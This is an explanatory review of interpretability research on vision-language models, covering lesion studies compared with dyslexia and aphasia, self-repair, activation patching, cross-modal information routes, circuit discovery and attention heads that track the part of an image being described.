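A region of the human brain called the visual word form area responds strongly to written words and is often less active in people with dyslexia. In *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for a counterpart to this region in Qwen2-VL-72B, whose language backbone has 80 layers.

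The researchers used a test from brain imaging to find units that respond more to written words than to other pictures. They showed the model pictures of words, scrambled words, faces and objects, and computed a t-statistic for each MLP unit: the difference between its average response to words and to the other pictures, divided by a measure of how much its responses vary. They then set the outputs of the highest-ranked units to zero, gradually increasing the share, and tested whether the model could still tell real words from invented ones such as "ablood". They stopped when accuracy fell below 65%, which is one standard deviation below the human average, after disabling 6.89% of the units.

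They then tested this model on 100 new letter strings, on 12 visual puzzles from Raven's Progressive Matrices, and on a task of choosing which of two pictures fits a sentence. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen units in the same layers.

| Change in accuracy | Word-selective units disabled | Random units disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Real or invented word | −32% | −21% |
| Visual puzzles | no significant change | −21% |
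| Matching a sentence to a picture | +10% | −13% |

The size of the reading deficit is not very informative, because the researchers kept disabling units until reading failed. Disabling random units also lowered the reading score by 21%, about two thirds of the loss from disabling the targeted units. The difference between tests is more informative. The model could still solve the puzzles and match the sentences without its word-selective units, while disabling an equal number of random units affected performance on all three tests. The selection method may partly explain this. Units that respond much more to words than to other pictures may already be close to zero when the picture contains no words, so setting them to zero would change little.

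This is a single dissociation, and the puzzle test is small. With 12 puzzles, one answer changes accuracy by more than eight percentage points. Honarmand and colleagues averaged over 20 runs, but the runs varied the pictures used to select units, not the puzzles. Two other models, Molmo-72B and Pixtral-12B, also showed impaired reading and no significant change on the puzzles. When the researchers disabled units in the backbone's attention layers instead, puzzle accuracy fell faster than reading, which hints at the missing half of a double dissociation. They mention this result in an appendix and did not pursue it.

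It is also uncertain whether the ability the model lost was reading. Deciding whether "ablood" is a word requires both recognising the letters and knowing English vocabulary, and no test presented the same strings as typed text, which would have separated the two. Some errors were not misreadings, since the damaged model sometimes returned nothing or kept repeating "image of the". The paper does not report how often this happened.

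The comparison with human dyslexia is weaker still. Accuracy fell by 8% on items that are confusing by sound, such as "beaf", but the drop on items with swapped letters, such as "golve", was not statistically significant. Honarmand and colleagues say this supports the view that dyslexia is mainly a problem with the sounds of words. In the human data they used for comparison, people with dyslexia did worse on both kinds of item, by 9% and 6%. Luke and colleagues, who collected those data in 2023, concluded the opposite, that dyslexics have "an orthographic, not a phonological deficit", in the words of their paper's title.

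Honarmand and colleagues also multiplied the units' activity by factors between −2 and 4. Only a factor of zero reliably and selectively impaired reading. Other factors either had little effect or made the output incoherent.

### Damaged models and people with aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage, most often from a stroke. Its many forms have well-documented patterns of error, so researchers can compare a damaged model with patients in more detail than a single accuracy score allows.

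Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, gave LLaVA 1.6 a standard clinical test in which patients name 175 drawings. The undamaged model named 158 correctly, and they used only those. They then damaged one of the backbone's 40 layers at a time by adding noise to its weights. In a chosen share of the layer's units, they replaced each weight $w$ with

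$$w(1+\epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

with $\sigma$ between 1.1 and 2.0. This is severe damage, since even at the lowest setting nearly one in five of the affected weights changes sign. But it is not ablation in the strict sense, because the units keep working, badly.

A classifier sorted the model's answers into the seven categories used for patients. Depending on the layer and the amount of noise, the model called peas "corn" (an error of meaning), produced non-words such as "sassd" for a tractor, or gave no answer. On average, 20% of answers were correct after damage to the first layer and 72% after damage to the last.

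The main result compares the model's errors with those of 278 people with aphasia. For 97.8% of them, Yang and colleagues found a setting that matched the patient's error counts in at least six of the seven categories, within the variation seen when people take the test twice. All seven matched for 79.5%. These figures come from a search over 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and noise, each repeated with 50 random choices of units and noise. When the researchers used each setting's typical result instead of its best run, the 97.8% fell to 55.8%.

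To check how much of the success came from the way the model's errors occur together, the study compared the model with artificial profiles in which each category's count was drawn independently. Five randomly drawn settings of the model matched a patient in at least six categories 34.9% of the time, while the artificial profiles did so 25.8% of the time. The model's errors therefore share some structure with the patients', but the advantage over the artificial profiles disappeared at the looser standard of five categories.

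The clearest difference between patients and the model is how often they replace a word with a real word that sounds similar, such as "pair" for "pear". Patients made this error in about 20 of the 175 answers on average, while the model's rate peaked at 3.5% of answers when averaged over layers. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model retrieves words from a vocabulary that is not organised by sound, so that damage produces non-words where a person might produce a similar-sounding word.

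A control experiment by Yang and colleagues is more informative about localisation than the match rates are. The layer and the amount of damage affected the match rate, but restricting the noise to units that were especially active during naming changed it by only about one percentage point. In the dyslexia study, by contrast, the choice of units determined which abilities survived. The model thus resembles patients in its outputs, and the researchers state that this does not imply a shared mechanism.

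An early comparison on 81 patients again shows that results depend heavily on the method of removal. Adding noise matched 36.5% of patients in all seven categories, cutting the units out matched 26.5%, and setting their weights to zero matched only 6.7%. The last two methods both silence the units completely, so they should have nearly the same effect. The study does not explain the gap, which may be partly due to the small number of repetitions.

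Roll and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion with text-only models. In five models of about a billion parameters each, they set random shares of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. They then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check the outputs for symptoms of aphasia. They scored 6,000 samples of human speech in the same way, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia.

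All the symptoms under study appeared in the models, but in different proportions. The meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human samples and 14.4% of the models' outputs. Failure to find a word was common in people, at 22.2%, and almost absent in the models, at 0.3%. The models got stuck in repetition far more often than people did, in 43.4% of outputs against 10.9%, partly because Roll and colleagues always had them choose the most probable next token, which encourages loops. In a smaller set labelled by clinicians, 33 pairs of symptoms clearly tended to occur together in people, but only three did in the models.

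The method of removal mattered less in this study, since replacing weights with their average instead of zero gave similar results. The models also showed some internal specialisation, with damage to MLPs producing more vague or formulaic text and damage to attention producing relatively more fluency problems and sound-like errors. But the two profiles differed by only 3.7 percentage points on the study's distance measure, which is too little to count as a clean dissociation.

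The two studies are compatible, because a search through many damaged models can find one whose error counts resemble a given patient's even though damaged models generally fail differently from people. Only the first study used images, and its task was naming drawings, so neither study shows how damage would affect a model's answers about photographs.

### Four neurons that everything depends on

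Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found that masking as few as four neurons stops LLaVA-1.5-7B from producing meaningful text (*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*). They ranked neurons by how active each was on photographs of ten kinds of object, then masked them in order, starting with the most active, until the model failed.

The four neurons are entries in the vectors that MLPs add to the residual stream. Two are in layer 1 and two in layer 30, counting from zero, out of 131,072 such entries in the backbone. Masking all four raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, from 2.2 to about 14,400 on pictures of dogs. When neurons in the MLP's long middle vector were masked instead, it took five to disrupt the model. Depending on which neurons were masked, the output was empty or consisted of repeated characters. Each set was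 sufficient for all ten kinds of object, while masking equally many random neurons had a negligible effect.

The model cannot name dogs without the four neurons, and the random control rules out general damage as the cause. By the usual standard, the neurons are therefore necessary for naming dogs. But the model cannot name cats, sofas or trains without them either, and Lu and colleagues report that it also collapses with text-only input. An ablation is evidence about dog naming in particular only if the result could have been different for another task. Here the result is the same for every task, so it gives no reason to connect these neurons with dogs, animals or even vision.

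*A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) describes a simpler case, a small network that hears a word and repeats it. Removing one unit, number 49, raised errors to as much as 80%. Errors were just as frequent for invented words as for real ones, which suggests that the unit doesn't store vocabulary. Testing only real words would have left that possibility open. The kind of error revealed more about the unit's role than the number of errors did, because it showed that the network was stopping too early.

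It is less clear what the four neurons in LLaVA do. Lu and colleagues suggest that masking them disrupts the step that maps the MLP's middle vector back into the residual stream, but they did not test this. They ranked LLaVA's neurons by the size of their activity alone, which selects the neurons whose removal subtracts the most. If these neurons' output is large but nearly constant, the model may depend on that constant and not on any information they carry. Mean ablation would distinguish these cases because it would leave the constant in place. A smaller set of neurons might also have the same effect. The last neuron on the list should not be treated as especially important, since in the five-neuron version the match between text and picture had already fallen to near chance after four neurons were masked, and masking the fifth only completed the collapse.

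When Lu and colleagues instead masked 17 to 30% of the neurons in the vision encoder, or 61 to 97% of those in the adapter, the text stayed fluent but no longer matched the image. This is a single dissociation between fluency and visual recognition. The reverse, in which fluency is lost but recognition survives, is hard to demonstrate from outputs, because there is no text to check when a model returns nothing. A probe on the model's internal states might reveal whether it still recognises a dog.

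The figure of four neurons also doesn't carry over to other models. InstructBLIP uses a closely related language model, but Lu and colleagues had to mask at least 1,000 neurons before it collapsed, and 14,400 for pictures of trains.

### When removal seems to do nothing

Ablation can also err in the other direction, by making a part that the model uses look unused. In the mouse experiment described earlier, silencing one half of a motor area had little lasting effect because the other half restored the plan. Similarly, within a single run of a neural network, later components can change their output in ways that make up for a missing one, which researchers call self-repair.

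Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 6 logits, and head A supplies 3 of them. A later head, B, also promotes "cat", but only when the residual stream does not yet point strongly in that direction. In an ordinary run B adds almost nothing. If a researcher removes A, B adds 2.5, and the lead falls only to 5.5:

$$\underbrace{0.5}_{\text{measured effect}} = \underbrace{3.0}_{\text{A's direct contribution}} - \underbrace{2.5}_{\text{added by B}}$$

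The measured effect is a sixth of A's contribution. If the researcher records only whether the answer changes, A appears to do nothing. Removing B alone also has almost no effect, which accurately reflects B's contribution to an ordinary run but hides its role as a backup.

Compensation can also happen without a second head, because the model rescales the final vector to a standard size before computing the logits. If removing a component makes that vector 10% shorter, the rescaling enlarges all the remaining contributions by about 11%, including those in favour of "cat".

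An ablation can leave performance intact for simpler reasons. Two components may be redundant, always supplying the same information, so that either is enough and the remaining one doesn't have to change when the other is removed. Or the correct answer may lead by so much that losing part of that lead makes no difference. When Neo and colleagues replaced 250 of the 576 visual tokens at random, an object covering 12.6 tokens lost between five and six of them on average, yet about three quarters of the descriptions still mentioned it.

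Removing several parts together can show that a model depends on parts that seemed unnecessary when removed one at a time. In a model with 7 billion parameters, Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms after damaging any single layer, and damaging pairs of components did little more. When they damaged several layers at once, zeroing a quarter of the weights in one of the MLP matrices caused repetition loops in 41% of outputs, compared with 2% for the same damage to the matrices that compute attention keys.

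Redundancy or a gradual build-up of damage would produce the same result, so it does not establish self-repair. To tell them apart, a researcher can record each later component's output before and after the removal. Under self-repair, some of these outputs support the original answer more strongly after the removal, whereas under redundancy they stay the same.

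## Transplanting activity between runs: patching and circuits

Activation patching tests whether a component's state is enough to restore an answer, whereas ablation tests whether the model can do without the component. In patching, researchers copy the state from a run in which the model gives one answer into a run in which it gives another, and measure how much the output changes.

### Clean run, corrupted run, patched run

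Suppose LLaVA-1.5 processes the photograph of the cat and answers "cat". This is the clean run, and the researcher saves every internal state. For the corrupted run, the researcher changes the input so that the answer changes, for instance by editing the cat into a dog. In the patched run, the model processes the dog picture again, but the researcher overwrites its state at one layer and position with the corresponding state from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from the transplanted state.

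The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "cat" minus the logit of "dog". A patch that raised both logits equally would bring the model no closer to either answer, and the difference ignores such changes. If it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the share recovered is

$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.5-(-2)}{4-(-2)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 75\%$$

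A value of 0% means the patch did nothing, and 100% means it fully restored the clean result. A negative value means it pushed the model further towards "dog".

The share recovered depends on the measure. If we convert the same three logit differences into probabilities, counting only the words "cat" and "dog", we get 98%, 12% and 92%, and the share recovered rises to 93%. Published studies use both measures, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

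A recovery of 75% shows that the copied state is largely sufficient for "cat" when everything else comes from the dog run, but not that it is necessary. To test necessity, a researcher copies the state from the dog run into the cat run, which is the same as resample ablation. The two tests can give different results. If two heads are redundant, copying either one into the dog run restores the answer, but removing either one from the cat run changes nothing. If the answer requires both heads, removing either one from the cat run destroys it, and copying only one into the dog run does not restore it.

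Some recoveries are also trivial. Patching the state at the last position after the last layer always recovers 100%, because the model computes the answer from that vector alone. Researchers want to know where in the network recovery begins.

### Why noise works badly on images

In text-only models, researchers often corrupted the input by adding random noise to the vectors of the words naming the subject. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted this method to BLIP, an older vision-language model in which one network encodes the question while reading the image and another produces the answer. They multiplied all 577 image vectors by random noise and then restored one state at a time. They used questions about colour, which BLIP answered correctly 80% of the time.

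The amount of noise was hard to choose, because too little left hardly anything to restore and too much did damage that no single patch could repair. They tried settings from 0.1 to 30 and chose 5. At that setting, restoring a state had a clear effect, averaged over 200 examples, only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the answer decoder.

Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process vision and language separately until the end, or that the last layers override earlier ones. A simpler explanation is that BLIP's question encoder attends to the image at every layer, so after a researcher restores a state in layer 5, six more layers still receive the noisy image.

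The image enters LLaVA only once, but patching after adding noise still failed. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, point out that text experiments usually add noise to fewer than five token vectors, whereas LLaVA has 576 visual tokens. When they added noise to all of these and to the words referring to the image, no patch restored the answer, even across ten neighbouring layers at once. Restoring one position still leaves hundreds of noisy ones that feed into later layers.

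Noise may not change the answer. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether a request was safe given a picture, such as "Can I cross now?" at a traffic light. The pictures came in pairs, one safe and one unsafe. In the 66 cases where a model had judged both pictures correctly, adding noise to the visual tokens of the unsafe picture changed the verdict to "safe" only 28 times.

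### Swapped words and edited pictures

Basu and colleagues solved the problem by changing the question but not the image. In the clean run of their example, the model sees a photograph of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?", and they record the probability of "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they replace "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so the model no longer needs the picture and "Seattle" becomes improbable. They then copy the output of an MLP or attention module, at one layer or several neighbouring ones, from the clean run into the corrupted run and record how much the probability of "Seattle" rises.

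The MLPs in layers 1 to 4 had the largest effect in LLaVA-7B, compared with layers 4 to 7 in the text-only Vicuna. Restoring a single layer had a visible effect in LLaVA, while Vicuna required restoring five at once. Basu and colleagues concluded that LLaVA retrieves stored facts from earlier layers than Vicuna does, and they later chose one of these early layers for a weight edit.

The comparison has two weaknesses. LLaVA received questions about "this building", while the text-only model received the name itself, and a name made of several tokens may take more layers to process. The method also reveals nothing about the visual positions, which come before the question. Their states are identical in the clean and corrupted runs, so copying them changes nothing. The experiment therefore locates where the words "this building" affect the answer, not where the model processes the picture.

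To study how a model uses an image, researchers have to change the image. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) edited one attribute, object or relation at a time. GPT-4o proposed a change, such as red to green, then one program outlined the relevant region and another repainted only that region. They discarded about 10% of the edits because the change had failed or had affected more than intended. They also kept only cases in which the model answered correctly on the original image and wrongly on the edited one, since otherwise there would be no correct answer to restore.

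The study used 12,647 yes/no questions and two models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Restoring activations at image positions mattered most in layers 0 to 5, and restoring them at question positions mattered most after layer 15. In between, the models combined image and question information, earlier for objects (layers 5 to 10) than for attributes and relations (layers 9 to 15). At LLaVA's last position, the most influential attention module was in layer 16 and the most influential MLP was in layer 18. Applying a logit lens to the important attention modules produced clues such as "ski" and "woman", while applying it to the MLPs produced "yes" or "no".

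Wang and colleagues also looked for single heads that help or harm, by replacing each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer. In LLaVA, head 11 in layers 29, 30 and 31 was harmful for attributes, objects and relations. Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones raised LLaVA's accuracy from 84.7% to 89.5%, while removing ten random heads left it at 84.6%. They picked the heads using the same questions they measured accuracy on, which inflates the gain. When they picked heads using a tenth of the questions, the gain was 2.7 points.

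Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues made the smallest edits. In their 60 pairs of pictures, every pixel outside a marked region is identical, and the region covers a median of 2.65% of the image. This greatly reduces the difficulty described earlier, that photographs have no equivalent of swapping one word. The two runs match position by position, so a researcher can patch only the tokens covering, for example, a traffic light that has turned red.

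### Two routes from the image to the answer

The model forms its answer at the last position, which can receive image information in two ways. Attention heads can copy it directly from the visual tokens, or the question's tokens can take it up first and pass it on. Studies have reached different conclusions about which happens.

Much of the evidence comes from attention blocking, also called attention knockout. Before a head converts its attention scores into weights, the researcher sets chosen scores to minus infinity, so that position $t$ gives position $t'$ a weight $A_{t,t'}$ of exactly zero. The head's other weights at position $t$ increase so that they still sum to one. The block cuts the connection between the two positions in that head without replacing the state at either one.

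Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied this to four LLaVA models and six types of question, cutting connections in nine neighbouring layers at a time. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, cutting connections from the image to the last position hardly changed the probability of the right answer for most question types. Cutting those from the question to the last position lowered it by up to about 30%. Cutting those from the image to the question's tokens had the largest effect, lowering the probability by about 60% on average in the first few layers, and by about 21% around layer 10 for four of the six types. The early drop came mainly from cutting off image patches without the relevant objects, and the later one from cutting off patches with them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the question's tokens first receive general information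 about the image, then details of the relevant objects, and then pass the result on.

Neo and colleagues reached a different conclusion with the 100 open questions from their ablation study. They blocked attention from the last position to the object's tokens and those directly around them in every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which reduced performance to 67% of its original level. Blocking it only in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82%, and blocking it only in the first ten layers had no effect. They inferred that the model extracts the object's identity directly from the visual tokens in the middle to late layers. But the model kept about two thirds of its performance when this attention was blocked in every layer, so some information must have reached the last position another way.

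Neo and colleagues also tested a proposal by Basu and colleagues, who had found that the words referring to the image drew most heavily on the last 36 or so visual tokens and suspected that these tokens summarise the picture. When Neo and colleagues stopped the last row of 24 visual tokens from attending to the others, performance did not change. This rules out a summary that the backbone writes into that row, at least for naming objects. The vision encoder could still write one, and it is the more likely source because Basu and colleagues saw the effect in the backbone's first attention layer.

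### The route depends on the task

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, used patching to compare the two routes. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B pairs of pictures with the same question but different answers. While the model processed one picture, they replaced the states of all the question's tokens, in every layer, with those from its run on the other picture. The visual tokens then supported one answer and the text tokens the other, so the output showed which the model relied on. They also ran attention blocking on the same tasks.

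| Task | Pictures | Answers that followed the text tokens | Change in accuracy when the last position cannot read the image | Change in accuracy when the question cannot read the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | Drawn shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Name an object | Photographs | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relate two objects | Drawn shapes | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relate two objects | Photographs | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
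| Locate an object | Drawn shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Locate an object | Photographs | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

The model named objects using the visual tokens directly, but it judged whether one object was left of another through the text tokens. It located a single shape on a plain background by the direct route and objects in photographs by the text route, perhaps because in photographs it first has to find the right object among others. When the prompt listed the permitted answers, naming an object also depended on the text tokens. The naming test used only 61 pairs of photographs, but the result is so one-sided that the small number hardly matters.

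These findings account for much of the disagreement. Neo and colleagues asked for the names of objects, which favours the direct route. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types list the possible answers, as in "wood or metal?", and others involve relations or positions in photographs. Later studies mostly fit this pattern:

- In LLaVA-1.6-7B, questions about where one object is relative to another depended most on the question's access to the image, out of the same six types (*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026)).
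- When LLaVA models had to locate an object, preventing all later tokens from reading it did damage in the early to middle layers but little afterwards (*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026)).
- For the safety verdicts of Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues, the edited region carried the verdict in early layers, the text after the image in middle layers and the last position from then on. Strengthening this text's attention to selected visual tokens corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards.

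The patching results show the model naming objects by the direct route, yet in the blocking results in the table, cutting that route didn't hurt its performance. Salazar and colleagues explain this by rerouting, with the text tokens supplying the information instead. They gave the model an image of pure noise, together with text states from a run on the real picture, and it picked the right answer from the candidates at least 81.9% of the time in every task. The text tokens therefore contain the object's name even when the model doesn't normally use it there, and the model can use it when the direct route is cut. *What's in the Image?* (2024) had used a similar test for longer outputs, in which the generated words could get image information only through the prompt's tokens.

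Rerouting does not explain all of these results. Neo and colleagues cut less of the direct route in LLaVA-1.5 than Salazar and colleagues did in Qwen3-VL, but saw more damage. LLaVA-1.5 may have a weaker backup route, although the two studies also used different questions. Salazar and colleagues also let special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a reply, keep passing information along. This may be why accuracy changed by no more than about two points when they blocked the last position from reading the question's tokens.

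### From single components to circuits

Patching one component at a time produces a list of influential parts. A circuit is a subset of components that is enough, to a stated degree, to perform one task. To find a circuit, researchers first need to score every candidate component, and there are too many to patch individually. LLaVA-1.5-7B has more than 350,000 MLP neurons at each position, or over 200 million across a typical prompt with an image.

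Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If a neuron's activity is $a$ in one run and $a'$ in the other, and the logit difference LD changes at a rate of $\partial \mathrm{LD}/\partial a$ when $a$ changes slightly, then swapping the activity should change the logit difference by about

$$(a' - a)\,\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{LD}}{\partial a}$$

If the activity changes by 0.5 and the rate is 2, the estimate is 1 logit. A single backward pass computes the rates for all components. The estimate assumes that the rate stays constant between $a$ and $a'$. This is often false, so a common refinement averages the rate over several inputs between the two prompts.

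The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring components and replaces all others with their states from the counterfactual prompt, one with a different answer. Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that survives:

$$F = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{all replaced}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full model}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{all replaced}}}$$

In the cat example, the full model has a logit difference of 4, and replacing everything gives −2. A circuit that gives 2.8 on its own has a faithfulness of 4.8/6, or 80%.

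### The same task as text and as an image

Models often do better on a task in text than on the same task in a picture. They count words in a list more accurately than objects in an image, for instance. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, looked for the reason by comparing circuits. They built five tasks in matching text and image versions:

- counting objects
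- adding or otherwise combining two numbers
- naming the colour of an object from its place in a scene
- recalling a fact about a person or landmark
- judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral

They studied Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. For each model and each task, in both its text and image versions, they scored every attention head and MLP neuron by attribution patching, averaging the gradient over five inputs. The circuit was the smallest set of top-scoring components whose faithfulness exceeded 80%. On average, circuits contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, which have more tokens to cover.

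The text and image circuits had little in common. Nikankin and colleagues divided the number of components found in both circuits by the number found in either, then corrected for the overlap expected by chance. The result averaged 18%, with close to zero at the positions holding the data (the picture or its text equivalent), 12% at the question's positions and 38% at the last position. The 12% is surprising because the question was practically the same in both versions. How low 12% is depends on how much two circuits for the same version would overlap if they were found from different prompts, since a ranking with many nearly equal scores will change from one set of prompts to the next.

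Different components can still do the same job. To test whether they do, Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts of the circuits and measured faithfulness again. For example, they replaced the text circuit's components at the question's positions with those from the image circuit. Faithfulness stayed high for swaps at the question's positions and at the last position, but it fell to the level of randomly chosen components when they swapped the components that process the data. The components that handle the question and produce the answer are therefore interchangeable between the two circuits, which differ in function mainly in how they process the picture or the list.

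This suggested that the visual tokens caused the accuracy gap. Nikankin and colleagues compared the states of visual tokens with those of the matching text at the same layer and found that they became more similar only late in the network, after later positions had already drawn information from the visual tokens. They therefore tried back-patching, in which they saved the visual tokens' states from a late layer in one run and inserted them at an early layer in a second run. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap to text.

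The gains were uneven. Pixtral improved by 17.8 points at judging sentiment, and without that result the average gain would be about 3.7 points. Fact recall improved by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and report the best for each case, which biases the results towards improvement. Back-patching also gives the visual tokens extra processing, which might help by itself. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text versions too, and the gain was smaller in about 79% of cases. That supports their explanation, but text had less room to improve.

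There is also some tension with LatentLens, which found that visual tokens entering the backbone already resembled text states from the middle layers. Comparing visual and text states at the same layer would not show this resemblance in the early layers but would show it in later ones, even if the visual tokens changed little.

### What an 80% threshold leaves out

A circuit with 80% faithfulness can give the right answer every time, as the one with a logit difference of 2.8 does, and still lack a fifth of the model's preference for that answer. Faithfulness is an average over prompts, so the shortfall may also be concentrated in certain cases. A circuit that works perfectly on four out of five pictures and not at all on the other also scores 80%, although it lacks whatever the model uses for that picture.

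Components outside the circuit can also contribute to the output without affecting the score, because their effects can cancel. If one adds 3 logits to "cat" and another subtracts 3, leaving both out doesn't change the score, even though both are active in every ordinary run. The omitted components also make Nikankin and colleagues' comparison less certain, because the text and image versions may share components that fell below the cut-off.

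The replacement states also hide part of what the task requires. Because they come from another prompt for the same task, they preserve whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the task is counting. The circuit only has to supply what differs between the two prompts.

Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, used a harsher replacement and got a very different result. They asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters whether one object was left of, above or in front of another. The corrupted run used a picture with the two objects' positions swapped. They ranked the heads by how much of the answer each restored, then used mean ablation to test the top-ranked heads both ways.

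Removing a median of one of 272 heads in Gemma3-4B, seven of 832 in Ministral3-3B and 12 of 1,152 in InternVL3.5-4B was enough to destroy at least 90% of the effect. But to restore more than half of the behaviour, the researchers had to keep the top-ranked 71 to 100% of heads. Replacing states with an average over many examples erases both which objects the question names and where they are in the picture, so the remaining heads had to contribute far more than in Nikankin and colleagues' test. The size of a sufficient circuit therefore depends heavily on what information the replacement states still contain.

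## Step-by-step accounts of how a model looks at an image

A circuit is only a list of parts, which is not enough to explain how a model performs a task. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) takes its standard for explanation from the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen, who argue that scientists explain a mechanism by finding its parts, working out what each one does, and determining how their organisation produces the phenomenon.

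Some researchers call their work mechanistic without aiming for a step-by-step account. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of the word in AI research. The narrowest technical use requires a causal claim, while a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a strict definition, under which an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace the process causally from end to end, and be falsifiable. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) contrasts such a causal chain with statistical correlations and general laws.

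A step-by-step account of a vision-language model must state each part's job, explain how those jobs fit together, and predict what a new intervention will do. The claim "Head 5 in layer 24 matters for naming cats" does none of these. Two 2026 studies of Qwen3-VL-8B come much closer to meeting these requirements.

### Heads that follow the description

*Gaze Heads* is about a single job, attending to the part of the picture that the model is describing. The researchers used comic strips because the panels are separate and have a fixed order. They joined six panels in a row, gave the strip to the model as one image, and asked what was happening in the first panel, then the second, and so on. For each question $k$, they measured how much of a head's attention went from the last position of the prompt to the visual tokens of each panel $j$. They averaged this amount, $A_{k,j}$, over 500 strips.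 The gaze score of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ is its average attention to the panel in question:

$$\text{GazeScore}(\ell,h) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}^{(\ell,h)}$$

A head that puts 40% of its attention on the panel named in the question scores 0.4. A head that always puts 60% on the first panel and none on the others scores 0.1, because it attends to the right panel for one question in six. A head that attends almost entirely to text scores close to zero, even if the little attention it gives the image goes to the right panel.

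The researchers kept the 100 highest-scoring of 1,152 heads, most of them in layers 20 to 28. When the model described a whole strip, these heads' attention moved from panel to panel along with the text. It moved in the opposite direction when the prompt asked for the panels in reverse.

To test whether this attention affects the output, they asked the model for the strip's main event while forcing the 100 heads to attend to one panel. They added a very large number to the heads' attention scores for that panel's tokens and subtracted it from the scores for the other panels' tokens. Claude Sonnet then judged which panel each answer fit best. On 500 new strips, with each panel as the target in turn, 83.1% of answers matched the target, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

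When the researchers forced 100 other heads, drawn at random from layers 20 to 35, 14.6% of answers matched. When they forced all 1,152 heads, 0.9% matched, because the model no longer produced coherent text. The match rate for random heads depends on where they are drawn from, and it was 38.6% when they came from the half of all heads with the lowest gaze scores. Forced attention can apparently pass on some information about a panel even through heads that do not normally follow the description, and it may put the model in states it never reaches by itself.

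The 83.1% figure is also the highest in the study. Redirecting only the top 10 heads gave 45.3%, redirecting 200 gave 73.0%, and the least favourable of five wordings of the question gave 64.7%. The way heads are chosen clearly matters, because when the researchers instead chose 10 heads by their attention to the image in a single run, they redirected 10.0% of answers.

They could also change the target panel while the model was writing, switching every 50 tokens in an order unrelated to the strip's. The model kept numbering its descriptions "1, 2, 3", but a judge that did not know the order matched 71.1% of the segments to the intended panel. The numbering therefore seems to depend on something other than these heads.

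On photographs, they directed the same 100 heads to the area around one object and asked the model to name the main object there. The model named the target in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% when they used random heads. For small objects, the rate was 61.7%.

The researchers repeated the search for heads in other models. The table gives the best result for each model and the number of heads that produced it.

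| Model | Vision encoder | Heads redirected | Answers matching the target | With random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | trained with the language model | 10 | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | trained with the language model | 75 | 72.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | trained with the language model | 100 | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | trained with the language model | 500 | 70.2% | 12.0% |
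| Ovis1.5-8B | trained with the language model | 100 | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | trained with the language model | 90 | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | trained with the language model | 140 | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | frozen | 160 | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | frozen | 100 | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | frozen | 10 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

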